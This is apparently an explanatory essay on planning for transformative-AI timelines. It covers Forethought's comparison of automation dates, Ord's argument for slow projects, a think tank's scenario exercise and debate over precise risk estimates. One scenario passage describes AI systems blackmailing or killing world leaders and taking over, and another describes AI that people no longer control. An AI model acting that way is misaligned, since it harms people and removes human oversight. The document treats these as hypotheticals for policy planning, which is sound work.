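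Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is a rough research note that accepts much of this reasoning but argues that it leaves out some advantages of later dates. It compares three worlds, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Money, researchers and knowledge can all grow before then. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would make it two to six times as large. AI progress after automation would probably be slower if automation came later, so people could have longer to use human-level AI for safety work. During that time, a funder could use as many AI researchers as she could pay for, without recruiting or training them.

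Forethought also adds a factor to the calculation for how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a tiny group then seizes power. Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated this factor by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding several such failures.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
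| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They mark down 2027 mainly because very fast progress could let a few people take control, and 2045 mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. Mia's values are three to five times Will's, but only the ratios within each column matter here. On Mia's numbers, someone should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 if she could reduce the chance of a takeover by at least 29% more there. On Will's, she would need 54% more. (Mia's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which makes 2045 look slightly better but leaves 2035 on top.)

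These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. The model's structure is more useful than its estimates, because it shows that someone can have more influence over the risk in one period and still do more good by working on another.

Forethought concludes that people who can start work against AI takeover immediately should plan for the earlier dates, while funders should plan for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. For work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively recommends planning for dates like 2045, because survival is more likely if AI arrives that late, which gives the work a better chance of mattering. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable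 if AI comes soon. Outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians and building a strong AI safety field in China all take time, so they suit later dates.

Ord uses his own career to argue for slow projects. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's distribution it would keep less than half. As Wiblin summarises Ord's view, a project with 10 times the impact of the alternatives easily makes up for even that loss. Ord grants that work done now may deserve extra weight because so few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should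 stick with it about half the time.

He thinks somebody should be preparing for each plausible arrival period, but individuals don't have to hedge and can specialise in the period where they have the most to offer. He thinks governments give too little weight to an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may give it too much. Specialising also protects slow projects from shifts in opinion about timelines, since nobody can build an institution over ten years if they redraw the plan after every shift. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why many experts' timelines had grown longer, but opinion shifted again before he published it.

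### Scenario planning

Planners can also write several detailed scenarios without assigning them probabilities. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios that start in 2025. They differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several rivals control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

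In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose patience. A leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the results are disappointing, AI shares crash, and people keep using cheap, modest AI tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor publishes a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards and attack businesses and local governments. In "Take-off", AI systems have almost entirely automated research at two companies by 2028. In one ending, there is widespread prosperity under AI that people no longer really control. In the other, the AI systems kill or blackmail world leaders in 2032 and take over.

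Policymakers are supposed to test each policy against all the stories and keep the policies that work in all of them. Better cyber defence, for instance, would help in both "Plateau" and "Take-off". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a plan, and people who would never agree on a median date can do it together. Concrete stories also make practical problems easier to notice. In "Take-off", for example, terrorists exploit a laboratory that makes DNA to order without checking what it is for.

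Without probabilities, however, a government can't use the scenarios to decide how much to spend, or which policy to choose when it can't afford them all. Suppose one policy would prevent $30 billion of damage in every scenario, and another would prevent $200 billion in "Take-off" and nothing in the others. The second prevents more damage on average if "Take-off" has more than a 15% chance. A planner who looks only for a policy that works in every scenario will choose the first, even if she thinks "Take-off" has a 50% chance. Readers may also assume that each of the five scenarios has a 20% chance, though CFG chose them partly to provoke thought.

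Scenarios still depend on judgements about likelihood, since somebody has to decide which futures to describe. CFG itself concludes that "non-disruptive" scenarios are unlikely. The scenarios' dates are another weakness. "Plateau" ends in 2029, so it covers a slowdown but not the highly capable AI that might follow in 2045. Ord's timeline places most of the probability after 2029.

### When precision matters

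Some people doubt that better estimates would change anyone's plans. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the largest existential risk. It says people would need to try as many promising projects as possible, and that the list of projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says it is unclear whether Carlsmith's recommendations changed when he raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%.

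This is largely right for somebody choosing between safety projects, because what matters is how much a project reduces the risk. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% each add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so a funder who wants to save as many lives as possible should value them equally. The poster says in a reply that both would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation, but only the second would, since it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%.

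The size of the risk matters more when an action reduces one danger and increases another. A company deciding whether to race a rival must weigh the danger of losing control of its own AI against the danger of what the rival would do with AI. It might race if the risk of losing control is 1%, but it should not if the risk is 50%. Such estimates also affect how long a company will delay a release for safety tests. A commenter who works on setting priorities said he would rather have credible risk estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk.

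Even someone who thinks the exact risk is unimportant needs to know when advanced AI is likely to arrive. Another commenter compares humanity to the driver of a car with failed brakes, rolling towards a cliff. She doesn't need to know whether the fall is 60% or 90% likely to kill her, but she will act differently if she has one minute than if she has ten days.

The date of transformative AI matters most for work that takes years and for choices that are hard to reverse. Ord argues that a European or international alternative to an American AI programme would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten. Export controls on chips could help the United States stay ahead until 2028, but by 2035 China would have had 13 years of extra incentive to build its own chip industry. An AI company that gives up some of its principles to please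 the current US government is also betting on an early date, because somebody else will be in office by the late 2030s.
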